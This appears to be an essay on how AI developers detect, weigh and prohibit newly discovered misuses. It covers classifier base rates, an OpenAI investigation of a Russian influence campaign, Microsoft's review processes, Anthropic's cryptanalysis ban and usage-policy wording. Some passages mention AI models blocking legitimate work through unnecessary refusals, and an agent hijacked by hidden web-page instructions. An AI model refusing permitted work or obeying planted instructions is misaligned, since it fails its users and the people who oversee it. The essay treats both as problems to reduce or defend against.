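Once a developer has identified a prohibited use, it can train a classifier to find more examples. But if the use is rare, most conversations the classifier flags will be innocent.

As a realistic rate, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests violating the company's election rules appeared in about 0.002% of all sampled conversations, whatever their subject. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026), the sample was 250,000 US consumer conversations drawn at random from the week of 21–27 September, so 0.002% is about five conversations. About 0.51% of the sample, or 1,275 conversations, concerned elections or voting. If all five violations were among them, the rate within election conversations was about 0.4%, nearly 200 times as high.

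Five violations are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. A sample of this size could plausibly contain five if the true rate were anywhere between about 0.0006% and 0.005%. The count may have been even lower. EconoTimes reports that another of Anthropic's figures, 0.01% for requests for voting recommendations, was the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If the 0.002% is also an upper end, the sample probably contained only about one violation.

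The rate may also change as an election approaches. On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, about ten times the September share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The company said misuse remained rare.

With those cautions, suppose that 0.002% of 10 million conversations violate a rule. A classifier catches 99% of the violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the permitted conversations:

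| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 198 | 2 | 200 |
| Permitted conversations | About 10,000 | About 9,989,800 | 9,999,800 |

Only about 2% of the flags are correct. The classifier is very accurate on each kind of conversation, but there are 50,000 permitted conversations for every violation, so even a tiny false positive rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. At five minutes per flag, a human reviewer would need about 850 hours to check them all. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 50 times lower.

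A second check can help a lot. Running the flagged conversations through another classifier with the same accuracy would leave 196 true violations and about ten false alarms, if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because the two classifiers would tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both might flag a political scientist who asks for examples of voter suppression.

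A single flag is weak evidence for banning anyone. Several flags on one account, or on a group of connected accounts, are much stronger evidence, unless they all result from the same mistake.

### From a suspicious account to a fake think tank

Account investigators can use information that no single conversation contains, such as when an account is active, how it is paid for and which other accounts behave similarly. This matters most when each request looks innocent. In distillation, for example, the pattern of requests reveals an attacker, according to Anthropic. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with unrelated ones to make them harder to notice.

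*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes an investigation of this kind. It began with social media posts that a group of ChatGPT users had generated, although OpenAI doesn't explain how it first noticed them. The users wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. They also used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. The combination was suspicious, although a Russian-speaking marketer living abroad might have innocent reasons to do some of these things.

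OpenAI found the finished posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some came from accounts with the name and logo of the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. Others came from accounts that appeared to belong to everyday users but did little except post the institute's articles.

The investigators then examined the institute's website, where OpenAI's own records were of little use because none of the articles came from OpenAI's models. They checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One, on migration, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Another was probably a machine translation, because it called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition of parties the "Svetofor coalition", using the word for traffic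 light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. The site also promoted a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favourably.

The same accounts led OpenAI to a set of Telegram channels. One user had written German posts for a channel that criticised Ukraine and the European Union. Another had designed logos for a dozen channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye.

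OpenAI banned the accounts and concluded that they belonged to a covert influence campaign from Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, confirmed part of what OpenAI reported. The institute's website listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. A handful of real people in Israel seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but OpenAI could not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

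The posts reached few people, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI could cut off the campaign's access to ChatGPT but could not stop the campaign, and Fortune (2026) reported that the website was still online after the bans.

This method depends on having an account to investigate. The operators used ChatGPT only for supporting work, and if they had written the posts themselves or run an open-weight model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had none. Investigators may also concentrate on harms they already know. Anthropic (2026) reported disrupting operations between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven familiar areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. The harm in the Burke case was also familiar, since OpenAI had studied influence operations before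 it released GPT-3, but the fake think tank and its index were a new way to carry one out. Account investigations seem better at revealing new methods like this than wholly new kinds of use.

### What users and other companies notice

Users can report problems to the developer. Anthropic accepts reports by email and through the thumbs-down button in its products, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), a page on a site that tracks companies' policies. Reporting works best when the user is also the person harmed, as when a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice. A fraudster has no reason to report a model that writes good scam messages, and the victims rarely know whether a model wrote the messages or which one it was.

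Other developers may have evidence about the same group. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with industry partners and the authorities where appropriate. In a case like the Burke Institute's, OpenAI could pass on the name of the website, and another developer could check whether its own users had mentioned it. Sharing helps because a group that loses its accounts at one company can move to another. But companies can share only what at least one of them has noticed, and details such as email addresses go out of date as soon as the group replaces them. Privacy law and commercial rivalry may also make companies reluctant to share much about their customers.

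### How journalists alerted Microsoft

Journalists and outside researchers can learn about a use from its effects or from people inside the organisation responsible, so they are especially important when the developer or cloud provider cannot see what its customer is doing.

In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Microsoft's standard terms prohibited using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. But the company had also promised its customers privacy, and it did not read the content that the Israeli defence ministry stored on its servers. A review that Microsoft described in May 2025 had found no evidence that the military had used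 its technology to harm people in Gaza.

After the Guardian's report, Microsoft opened a new review. It examined its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and staff messages, but still did not look at the ministry's content. On 25 September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including details of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

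Microsoft already had the relevant business records, but it needed the press to tell it what to look for. Storage bills can show that a customer keeps an enormous amount of data in a particular country, but not that the data consists of intercepted phone calls. Once reporters made that claim, Microsoft could check whether its records were consistent with it.

The case also shows that this route is slow and uncertain. Seven weeks passed between the first article and Smith's announcement, and the Guardian reported that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of publication. Reporters also need sources who will take risks, and editors are more likely to pursue a military surveillance programme than a small company that screens tenants with a chatbot. A developer that relied on the press would learn about a few serious cases and miss most others.

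### Monitoring and privacy

The more closely a developer examines conversations, the more it intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong. In the calculation about false alarms, staff who read every flagged conversation would read about 10,000 innocent ones to find 198 violations. Those 10,000 would probably be more sensitive than average, because a classifier for self-harm or extremism tends to wrongly flag conversations about those subjects.

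Tools such as Clio reduce the intrusion by showing analysts only clusters of conversations. Anthropic had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks attacking the data from its 2026 studies. They failed to identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. This should protect people better, but it will also hide more of the rare uses. The change concerns data that Anthropic shares with outsiders, so the company could sensibly keep a lower minimum for its own safety staff.

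Aggregates are also not enough for enforcement. To ban the search-engine spammers, Anthropic had to trace a cluster to particular accounts. ConductAtlas notes that the company's staff may review what users write. A reasonable compromise is to start with aggregates, open individual conversations only when there is a specific reason to suspect someone, and record who looked and why. This still exposes some innocent people's conversations, but far fewer than reading every flagged one would.

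Developers can't study some customers in this way because of zero-retention agreements, under which a developer does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. A hospital or law firm may want such an agreement because its prompts can contain patients' records or clients' secrets. Tamkin and colleagues excluded these customers from their published analysis, along with other business customers. The outside studies of 2026 also covered only consumer accounts. The published evidence on how people use Claude therefore leaves out most business use, where deployers may be building products that nobody at Anthropic has thought about.

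A real-time safeguard can still check a zero-retention customer's requests as they arrive, but, as with other customers, it detects only what the developer designed it to detect. When the developer learns of a new harmful use, it can search ordinary users' stored conversations for earlier examples, but it can't do this for zero-retention customers because it has deleted their data.

Developers have some ways to narrow this gap without storing content. They can keep records of volume, timing and payment, as Microsoft did, and investigate customers whose activity doesn't match their stated business. They can run an automated check on content before deleting it and keep only a count of the topics, although small counts could reveal something about a single customer. They can also require the deployer, which often has its own logs, to monitor its users and report serious problems, but this works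 less well when the deployer is breaking the rules.

None of these measures would reliably reveal a new use that looks ordinary from outside. It therefore makes sense for a developer to examine customers more carefully before agreeing not to keep their data, and to refuse such agreements for its most dangerous capabilities. But some legitimate researchers and companies with confidential work would then lose access to those capabilities, or have to accept that the developer may read what they write.

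## Deciding whether to prohibit a newly found use

Once a developer has found a new use, it can prohibit it, allow it under conditions or leave it alone. Most new uses need no decision, since asking Claude to interpret a dream harms nobody. The hard cases are dual-use, meaning that they serve both legitimate and harmful ends, as a tool for finding software flaws does. For these, a developer can work through five questions:

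1. How severe, likely, widespread and reversible is the harm?
2. How much uplift does the system give?
3. What would legitimate users lose?
4. Can the developer tell legitimate users from harmful ones?
5. Could it enforce a ban?

The order saves work, because a developer that finds the harm trivial or the uplift negligible can stop there.

The list combines two published approaches. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, ask when it is worth restricting what an AI system can do or who may use it. Nearly every such restriction also hinders good uses, a problem they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) covers harm in more detail. Anthropic's checklist for its usage policy has five kinds of harm, from physical harm to loss of individual autonomy. For each, the company considers seven factors: likelihood,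 scale, affected populations, duration, causality, technology contribution and mitigation feasibility. It doesn't define these factors or say how it weighs them, and it describes the approach as still evolving.

### How bad the harm is and how much the system adds

Developers have to consider a harm's severity and likelihood together. Spam is common but each message does little damage, while an attack with a new toxin would be very rare but could kill many people. Anthropic handles catastrophic risks like the toxin attack mainly under its separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. The harm framework also covers other risks.

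The harm a feature can do also depends on the software it is used with. When Anthropic assessed the tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it considered which software Claude might control. Banking software raised the risk of fraud, and communication tools raised the risk of phishing and influence operations. Anthropic kept the tool but set stricter thresholds for enforcement.

If two uses do similar harm at first, a developer has more reason to prohibit the one whose harm can't be reversed. In the United States, a cardholder can challenge unauthorised charges above $50, so a victim of card fraud can often recover most of the money. The victim of a fake intimate image has no comparable remedy once other people have copied it. Reversibility is easy to overlook. Anthropic's closest factor is duration, which isn't quite the same because a brief harm can have permanent effects.

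The second question is how much of this harm is due to the system. Anderljung and Hazell describe a 2021 experiment in which two researchers altered MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, the program had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted were deadlier than known chemical weapons such as VX. The researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, so a developer that blocked the same request on its own servers would do little to stop a competent chemist with a laptop.

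Anderljung and Hazell still favour restricting such programs. They argue that reducing the number of people who can cause the harm is useful even if some can build their own tools, and that there are few good ways to limit the damage after a chemical attack. This seems right, but the argument is about people with limited skills, for whom the uplift may be large even when it is close to zero for an expert. A developer should therefore estimate uplift for the people who are likely to try.

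Uplift also changes over time. If a rival releases an equally capable model with no restrictions, a ban may prevent very little harm, even if it prevented a good deal a few months earlier.

### What a ban would cost and whether it would work

The loss to legitimate users extends beyond paying customers. Anderljung and Hazell point out that if developers keep academics away from their best models for fear of misuse, society becomes less able to examine what those models can do.

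None of the seven factors in Anthropic's framework concerns benefits, so a team that used only those factors could conclude that a use is harmful without asking who depends on it. Anthropic does discuss benefits elsewhere in the same post, where it reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals after the company improved the model's handling of ambiguous requests.

If a use has almost no legitimate value, the developer has little need to distinguish legitimate users from malicious ones. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of DeepNude, an application that removed the clothes from photographs of people. They would welcome a restriction that made such a system worthless. Anthropic similarly distinguishes ransomware, which has little or no defensive use, from searching for software vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders need to do.

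Phishing is much harder to prevent, because an email's purpose often isn't clear from its text. Anderljung and Hazell conclude that stopping a language model from writing phishing emails would be technically difficult and could noticeably interfere with good uses.

Anderljung and Hazell suggest looking for a better point to intervene. They describe a "Misuse Chain" in which someone acquires a capability, uses it to cause harm, and then other people respond. Those who intervene later in the chain can know more. For instance, an email provider may know that a message supposedly from a bank was sent from an unrelated address, while the language model's developer doesn't. Anderljung and Hazell therefore think that restrictions on capabilities are warranted when later measures are inadequate, the possible harm is large, and the restriction can be well targeted. Capabilities for making toxins meet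 these conditions better than capabilities for phishing do.

A written prohibition may be worthwhile even if no filter could enforce it. For example, Anthropic bans fake independent websites, but a filter for articles written for such sites would also block a lot of honest copywriting. The written rule covers only deception, so it doesn't restrict honest copywriters, and it gives Anthropic clear grounds to close a network of accounts once investigators have found one. Most of the burden on legitimate users comes from how a developer enforces a rule, so developers should assess the wording and the enforcement separately.

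### Putting numbers on the decision

A developer can combine its answers in a simple formula. Suppose it receives N requests of some kind, and a share m of them are misuse. It is considering a measure that would stop a share d of the misuse and block a share f of the legitimate use. Each misuse does harm worth h, of which a share u is due to uplift and the rest would have happened anyway. Each legitimate request has a benefit of b. The net gain is then:

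N × [m·d·u·h − (1 − m)·f·b] − running cost

The first product in the brackets is the harm prevented per request, and the second is the benefit lost.

In an invented example, a developer receives a million requests, of which one in every thousand is misuse. The uplift share is 30%, harm is $2,000 per misuse, the benefit is $20 per legitimate request, and there is no running cost. A filter that stops 90% of the misuse and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate use would prevent $540,000 of harm and cost legitimate users $199,800, for a net gain of $340,200. A total ban, which here means blocking every request of this kind, would prevent $600,000 of harm but lose $19.98 million of benefit, for a net loss of $19.38 million.

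The results depend heavily on the harm per misuse:

| Harm per misuse | Net gain from the filter | Net gain from the total ban |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | −$64,800 | −$19.83 million |
| $2,000 | $340,200 | −$19.38 million |
| $100,000 | $26.80 million | $10.02 million |
| $1,000,000 | $269.80 million | $280.02 million |

The ban is better than doing nothing if each misuse does more than $66,600 of harm, but it is better than the filter only above about $659,000. Between those values, a developer that compared the ban only with doing nothing would adopt it, even though the filter is better. The ban stops the last 10% of misuse that the filter misses, or 100 cases per million requests, but gives up $19.78 million of legitimate benefit to do so.

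With the other values unchanged, the filter does more harm than good if the uplift share falls below about 11%, or if fewer than about one request in 2,700 is misuse. Much real misuse is rarer than that. Anthropic reported a rate of 0.002% for violations of its election rules. At that rate, the filter would do more good than harm only if it blocked fewer than about one legitimate request in 1,850.

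Anderljung and Hazell express the trade-off as the product of two ratios. The Value Ratio is the ratio of misuses to uses, multiplied by the ratio of the average harm of a misuse to the average value of a use. The Targetedness Ratio is the share of misuses that the measure catches divided by the share of uses it catches, multiplied by the ratio of its average effect on the misuses to its average effect on the uses. (One sentence in their paper inverts this ratio, but their equation has it this way.) If the product is above 1, the harm the measure prevents is greater than the benefit lost.

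In the example, the Value Ratio is about 0.1 because each misuse does 100 times as much harm as a legitimate request does good, but misuses are about a thousandth as common. The Targetedness Ratio is 27 for the filter and 0.3 for the total ban, if the uplift share counts as the average effect on misuses. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 2.7 for the filter and 0.03 for the ban, which matches the formula's result that only the filter is worthwhile.

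However, when two measures are both worthwhile, the one with the higher product isn't always better. If each misuse did $1 million of harm, the product would be about 1,350 for the filter and 15 for the ban, yet the ban's net gain would be $10 million larger. Ratios are useful for rejecting bad measures, but a developer should compare the remaining ones by net gain.

### What the formula leaves out

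The formula assumes that enough benefit can outweigh any harm, but this isn't true of rights violations. Suppose a landlord tracks tenants without their consent, and the tracking reduces theft, which saves thousands of other tenants money. The total benefit might exceed the harm, but most people would still say that the landlord has wronged the tracked tenants. A developer that takes rights seriously would rule out some uses before applying the formula.

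The formula also doesn't account for who bears the losses. If a filter blocks 1% of legitimate requests, the blocked requests could be spread thinly over all users or could include almost everything that a few people ask. The formula gives both cases the same score, although the second is less fair. For example, a filter may block most requests from sexual health educators while hardly anyone else notices it.

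A developer also rarely knows what share of requests is misuse, and for a new kind of catastrophe it has no experience from which to estimate the harm per misuse. If the misuse share in the example could be between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, the filter could result in anything from a loss of about $146,000 to a gain of $340,200. When the possible harm is very large, a small change in a guessed probability can reverse the conclusion about whether the filter is worthwhile.

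The formula has two smaller omissions, which have opposite effects. It discounts harm that would have happened anyway, but it doesn't discount benefits in the same way, although many blocked users could turn to another model. It also leaves out that reducing misuse can make a technology more useful for everyone. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that internet users would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it. Email would then be worth much less, even to people who never fall for a scam.

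I would not trust the formula's output to the nearest million.

 Its main value is in showing a developer which unknown matters most, and so what to measure before deciding.

### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review

Microsoft has the best-documented procedure for deciding such cases, although it mostly covers the company's own products and custom projects, not uses that customers invent. In its answers to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme through which AI companies describe their practices, Microsoft separates restricted, unsupported and sensitive uses. Its Office of Responsible AI sets specific limits on restricted uses. Unsupported uses are foreseeable uses that Microsoft didn't design or test the system for, or that it advises customers to avoid. Sensitive uses could significantly affect people or society, and staff must notify the office of them.

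Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives the triggers for a Sensitive Uses review. A project qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could:

- have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, such as a system that prioritises access to healthcare
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, such as a safety alert system in a factory
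- restrict or undermine human rights, such as computer vision in public spaces that could limit freedom of assembly

These triggers depend on effects, so they can cover a use that nobody has listed. Someone still has to foresee the effect and report it.

After notification, the product team and the reviewers identify the risks, measure them and reduce them, and Microsoft checks the results before release. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, qualified for review because it can act on a user's behalf. The reviewers and Microsoft's adversarial testers were concerned about risks including harmful content and hidden instructions in web pages that could take control of the agent. The product team tested for these and added safeguards. Cowork needs the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original instructions gave permission. It also refuses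 to evaluate an individual employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics such as ethnicity. Microsoft offered Cowork to a limited group in March 2026 and released it generally in June.

The review of Copilot Health, which answers questions using a person's health records, found that a factually correct answer could still be unsafe if the person left out a relevant detail. For example, someone who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long-haul flight. Microsoft designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped to evaluate it. In May 2026 the company released it to selected adults in the United States.

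In both cases Microsoft changed the product and limited the first release. It blocked particular uses of Cowork, such as rating individual employees, and released it for other uses. This suggests that developers often have options between a complete ban and no ban.

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including more than 450 from July 2025 to June 2026. Over 30% of the recent cases involved agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% were custom projects for customers. Of the custom projects, nearly 21% were in healthcare and life sciences and 10% in financial services. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports Microsoft's claim that it declined to build and deploy some applications after review, but the figures don't include a count of refusals, so it is hard to tell how strict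 the process is.

Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the team also compares the cases it reviews and turns what it learns into internal policies. In 2025 the company added an Emerging Technologies programme to study capabilities that its formal policies may not yet address, such as an AI system's memory of earlier conversations. A council led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, oversees the wider responsible AI programme, and a board committee receives regular updates.

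Anthropic has published less about who makes these decisions. It says its Safeguards team includes specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. When it revised its usage policy in August 2025, it cited user feedback, changes to its products, new regulation and its enforcement priorities. These are sensible inputs, but they don't let outsiders predict which uses will need a decision, whereas Microsoft's triggers do. A standing review might have helped OpenAI, which took longer to act on some misuse of GPT-3 because it had no clear policy to apply.

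### The ban on new ways to break encryption

On 8 December 2026, Anthropic prohibited people from using Claude to find new or better ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems behind it. Cryptography protects bank payments and private messages with problems that computers can't solve in any practical amount of time. Someone who finds a faster way to solve them may be able to read the messages or forge digital signatures.

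Anthropic already had evidence that its models could help. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

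The December findings were more serious. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged a rapid switch to newer encryption. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption* that flaws found by AI were behind the warning. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and were withholding their methods. They promised stronger safeguards against helping anyone develop new attacks. Anthropic introduced its ban the following Tuesday.

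Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* describes new safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. They cover research into attacks on current standard algorithms, their post-quantum replacements and the design of secure communication protocols. Customers may still add encryption to an app, look for bugs in cryptographic code and replace outdated ciphers. This distinction is sensible because a weakness in the mathematics, unlike a bug in a particular program, affects everyone who relies on the algorithm.

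The harm would be widespread and difficult to reverse. A software company can often fix a bug within days, but replacing an encryption algorithm takes much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Replacing the algorithm also wouldn't protect old messages that an attacker had already copied.

How much Opus 5.5 could help an attacker is less certain, because the December findings came from unreleased models and are only indirect evidence. The joint statement also acknowledges that "American labs are not the only research labs". Anthropic's ban would not prevent a foreign laboratory from making the same discovery, though it may give defenders a few more months.

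Whether an attacker could use a model's output depends partly on the kind of attack. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a full attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. A small speed-up like the one on AES is much harder to check, and checking it often requires human experts. So the most dangerous results are also the easiest for a person with little expertise to confirm. This supports a ban on complete attacks more strongly than a ban that also covers every theoretical improvement.

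### What mathematicians lose

Anthropic expects the safeguards to affect less than 0.006% of Opus sessions. It warns that they may block permitted work, including the design of new cryptography and research in number theory and computational complexity (the study of how difficult problems are for computers to solve). Users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can report mistaken blocks with a feedback command.

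A figure for all sessions is a poor measure of how the safeguards affect the people they interrupt most. Hardly anyone uses Claude for number theory, so the safeguards could block most of a cryptographer's work and still affect almost no sessions overall. Anthropic would show this effect more clearly if it published the share of legitimate mathematical sessions that the safeguards interrupt.

The formula shows why the company might accept this loss. Suppose that all 60 sessions per million are legitimate and worth $1,000 each, so the loss is $60,000 per million sessions. Suppose also that a broken algorithm would do $1 billion of harm, that the uplift share is 30%, as before, and that the safeguards stop 90% of attempts. The safeguards would be worthwhile if just one session in 4.5 billion would otherwise lead to such an attack. But with a harm that large, almost any guess about likelihood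 supports a ban, so the calculation is a weak test.

It also assumes that blocked research has only modest value, which many cryptographers would dispute. They come to trust an algorithm after many people have tried to break it and failed. In a passage Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking algorithms, because the world is now choosing its new ones. A flaw found in a candidate before anyone adopts it does little harm. Green wrote this in July, before the companies announced weaknesses in algorithms already in use, but his point about new candidates still holds.

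It isn't clear whether the July research on HAWK would violate the new rule. HAWK was not widely used, but the safeguards cover post-quantum replacements. Anthropic could reduce the loss of useful research by explicitly permitting work on algorithms that nobody has yet adopted, since breaking one would teach its designers a great deal and gain an attacker little.

The ban also applies to customers in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted security professionals access with fewer filters. Anthropic gives no reason for including them. A plausible one is that vetting screens for bad intentions but doesn't prevent leaks. An honest researcher who finds a bug can usually report it to whoever maintains the software. No single owner can fix a common algorithm, so a researcher who found an attack on one would have to keep it secret for months or years, and anyone who stole it could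 do as much damage as a malicious user. A blanket rule also means Anthropic doesn't have to judge which researchers could keep such a secret.

A ban based on this reasoning also restricts legitimate research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company wanted to make Claude hard to misuse while putting powerful AI "in the hands of defenders", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to crack encryption* (2026), and academic cryptographers are among those defenders. The joint statement defends the companies' own tests on the grounds that finding weaknesses early gives people time to act. It also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If these arguments are right, outside researchers have a good claim to some access, perhaps inside a secure facility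 under the same secrecy as Anthropic's staff.

On the evidence so far, the ban seems justified for algorithms that people already rely on, at least until they have had time to replace them. It is harder to justify for new candidate algorithms, and Anthropic still needs to explain why it excludes every vetted researcher.

### Whether private companies should decide

A few companies now decide whether mathematicians may use some of the most capable AI systems for a whole branch of their subject. These companies are unelected and have their own interests. Klyman observes that "developers alone decide what constitutes acceptable use" and rarely explain how they enforce their rules. He also found that some developers used their policies to keep competitors or particular industries away from their models.

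The objection is stronger when people disagree about whether a use is harmful. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, but they concede that the concept is "undeniably contentious and political" because what counts as harmful depends on values. They therefore keep to fairly clear cases. Few people would defend a right to design nerve agents, but many would defend using AI in an election campaign, which OpenAI forbids.

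Defenders of the companies can reply that any business may choose its customers, and that a user who is refused can go elsewhere. This argument is reasonably strong for political campaigning, which Anthropic allows, but weak for cryptanalysis. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their new safeguards together, so a mathematician who needs one of the strongest models may have few alternatives.

A developer can't avoid deciding whether to allow a newly found use. If Anthropic had waited for Congress to pass a law on cryptanalysis, it would have allowed the use in the meantime, even though it knew more about the danger than almost anyone in Congress. But urgency justifies only a temporary decision, and doesn't give the company a special claim to make the permanent one.

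Handing every decision to the government would not necessarily make those decisions more legitimate. TechSpot cites a Reuters report that the NSA wants to see significant discoveries early and may seek to require security clearances for sensitive work. Senator Ron Wyden objected that Americans "will not be safer" if AI companies halt cryptographic research or let the NSA control encryption. An intelligence agency may want to exploit a weakness that everyone else would want to fix. A government can also be a customer with an interest in what is prohibited, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses.

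Companies can make their decisions more accountable while still making them themselves. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect members of its board. The trust may restrain commercial pressure, but the trustees answer to the company's mission, not to users. Anthropic also hears appeals from people whose accounts it has banned. It reports that from July to December 2025 it received about 52,000 appeals and overturned about 1,700 bans, equal to roughly 3% of the number of appeals. The low figure could mean that most bans were correct or that the reviewers rarely disagreed with their colleagues. Users can use these appeals to dispute whether they broke a rule, but not to challenge the rule itself.

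A mathematician who objects to the cryptanalysis ban needs a way to challenge the rule itself. Anthropic could publish its reasons, invite comments from outside cryptographers and set a date by which it must renew the ban or let it lapse. It would have to keep some details secret, because people can evade a detection method more easily once they know how it works. But it could explain why it excludes vetted researchers without revealing how its filters detect attacks.

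## Writing the new rule and withdrawing old ones

A developer that has decided to ban a use can write a new rule or add a clearer example to an old one. A new rule is easier to notice, but it may suggest that the use was allowed until then. A clearer example avoids this problem and lets the developer keep acting against people who were already breaking the old rule.

Anthropic described most of the changes in the revision it announced on 8 October 2026 as clarifications. But clarifications can still matter to customers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a guide for German product teams, points out that once a restriction is in the text, a company's clients or its own lawyers can hold the company to it.

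### One section on deception

Anthropic found state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. Its policy already banned this, but the clauses were spread across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The company moved them into one section on deceptive campaigns, which covers both political and commercial deception. The section also applies to people who build the tools for such campaigns or sell them as a service.

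Anthropic was partly undoing its own earlier drafting. Its September 2023 policy had a single heading for deceptive content, which covered fake reviews, coordinated fake accounts and bots posing as people. The June 2024 version put bots posing as people under privacy, fake reviews under fraud and fake personas under misinformation. A marketing agency checking whether it could run fake review sites would then have had to read several sections.

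The new section also bans planting deceptive content in the sources that AI systems use to answer questions. For example, an agency may not build a dozen review sites that look unrelated but all recommend the same mattress. The mattress company can still publish a comparison under its own name, because Anthropic bans only content that misrepresents its "origin, authorship, or independence".

This wording names a specific method but applies to any subject, which seems a good combination. A narrower ban on fake mattress reviews would soon have to be followed by one on fake vitamin reviews, while a broader ban on "manipulating AI systems" could cover almost any attempt to be quoted by a chatbot. The weapons section similarly names targeting software, fire control and the arming of drones, but also covers other systems designed to deliver lethal or destructive force.

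### Where the exceptions are written

A broad rule often needs exceptions, and users can rely on them more safely if they are written into the policy. Anthropic's rule on computer intrusion has a clear exception for authorised security research, so testers can check that it applies before they start work.

The exceptions to the surveillance rule are less useful. Anthropic allows journalism, content moderation and authorised security research, among other things, but only if they "are not used for the purposes prohibited above". One of those purposes is tracking a person's property without their consent. A reporter who follows a sanctioned businessman's yacht through public shipping records is doing journalism but is also tracking property without consent, so the exception does not protect them.

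Anthropic's new rule bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The company is examining whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026). It says the rule is meant for extreme, repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, pushback and research on models remain allowed, but the policy does not state these exceptions.

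The words "sustained" and "needless" probably settle most borderline cases. Someone who swears at Claude over a failed program isn't engaged in sustained abuse, and a researcher who tests how a model responds to insults has a reason to do it. But reasonable people could disagree about a user who spends weeks writing a story in which Claude plays a torture victim. Anthropic could have settled more of these cases by adding a sentence to the policy, as it did for parody and satire in the section on disinformation. Cornelißen expects the rule to matter only in extreme cases and considers it the least important change for companies that build products on Claude.

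### From learning of a violation to suspecting one

Anthropic also changed the condition for enforcement. The September 2025 policy allowed the company to act "if we learn that you have violated" the rules, and the new one allows it to act "if we suspect that you may have violated" them. Rijo notes that the company at the same time added two milder responses, a warning and a limit on access, to the existing options of throttling, suspension and termination. Anthropic had listed a warning in its 2023 policy and dropped it in 2024.

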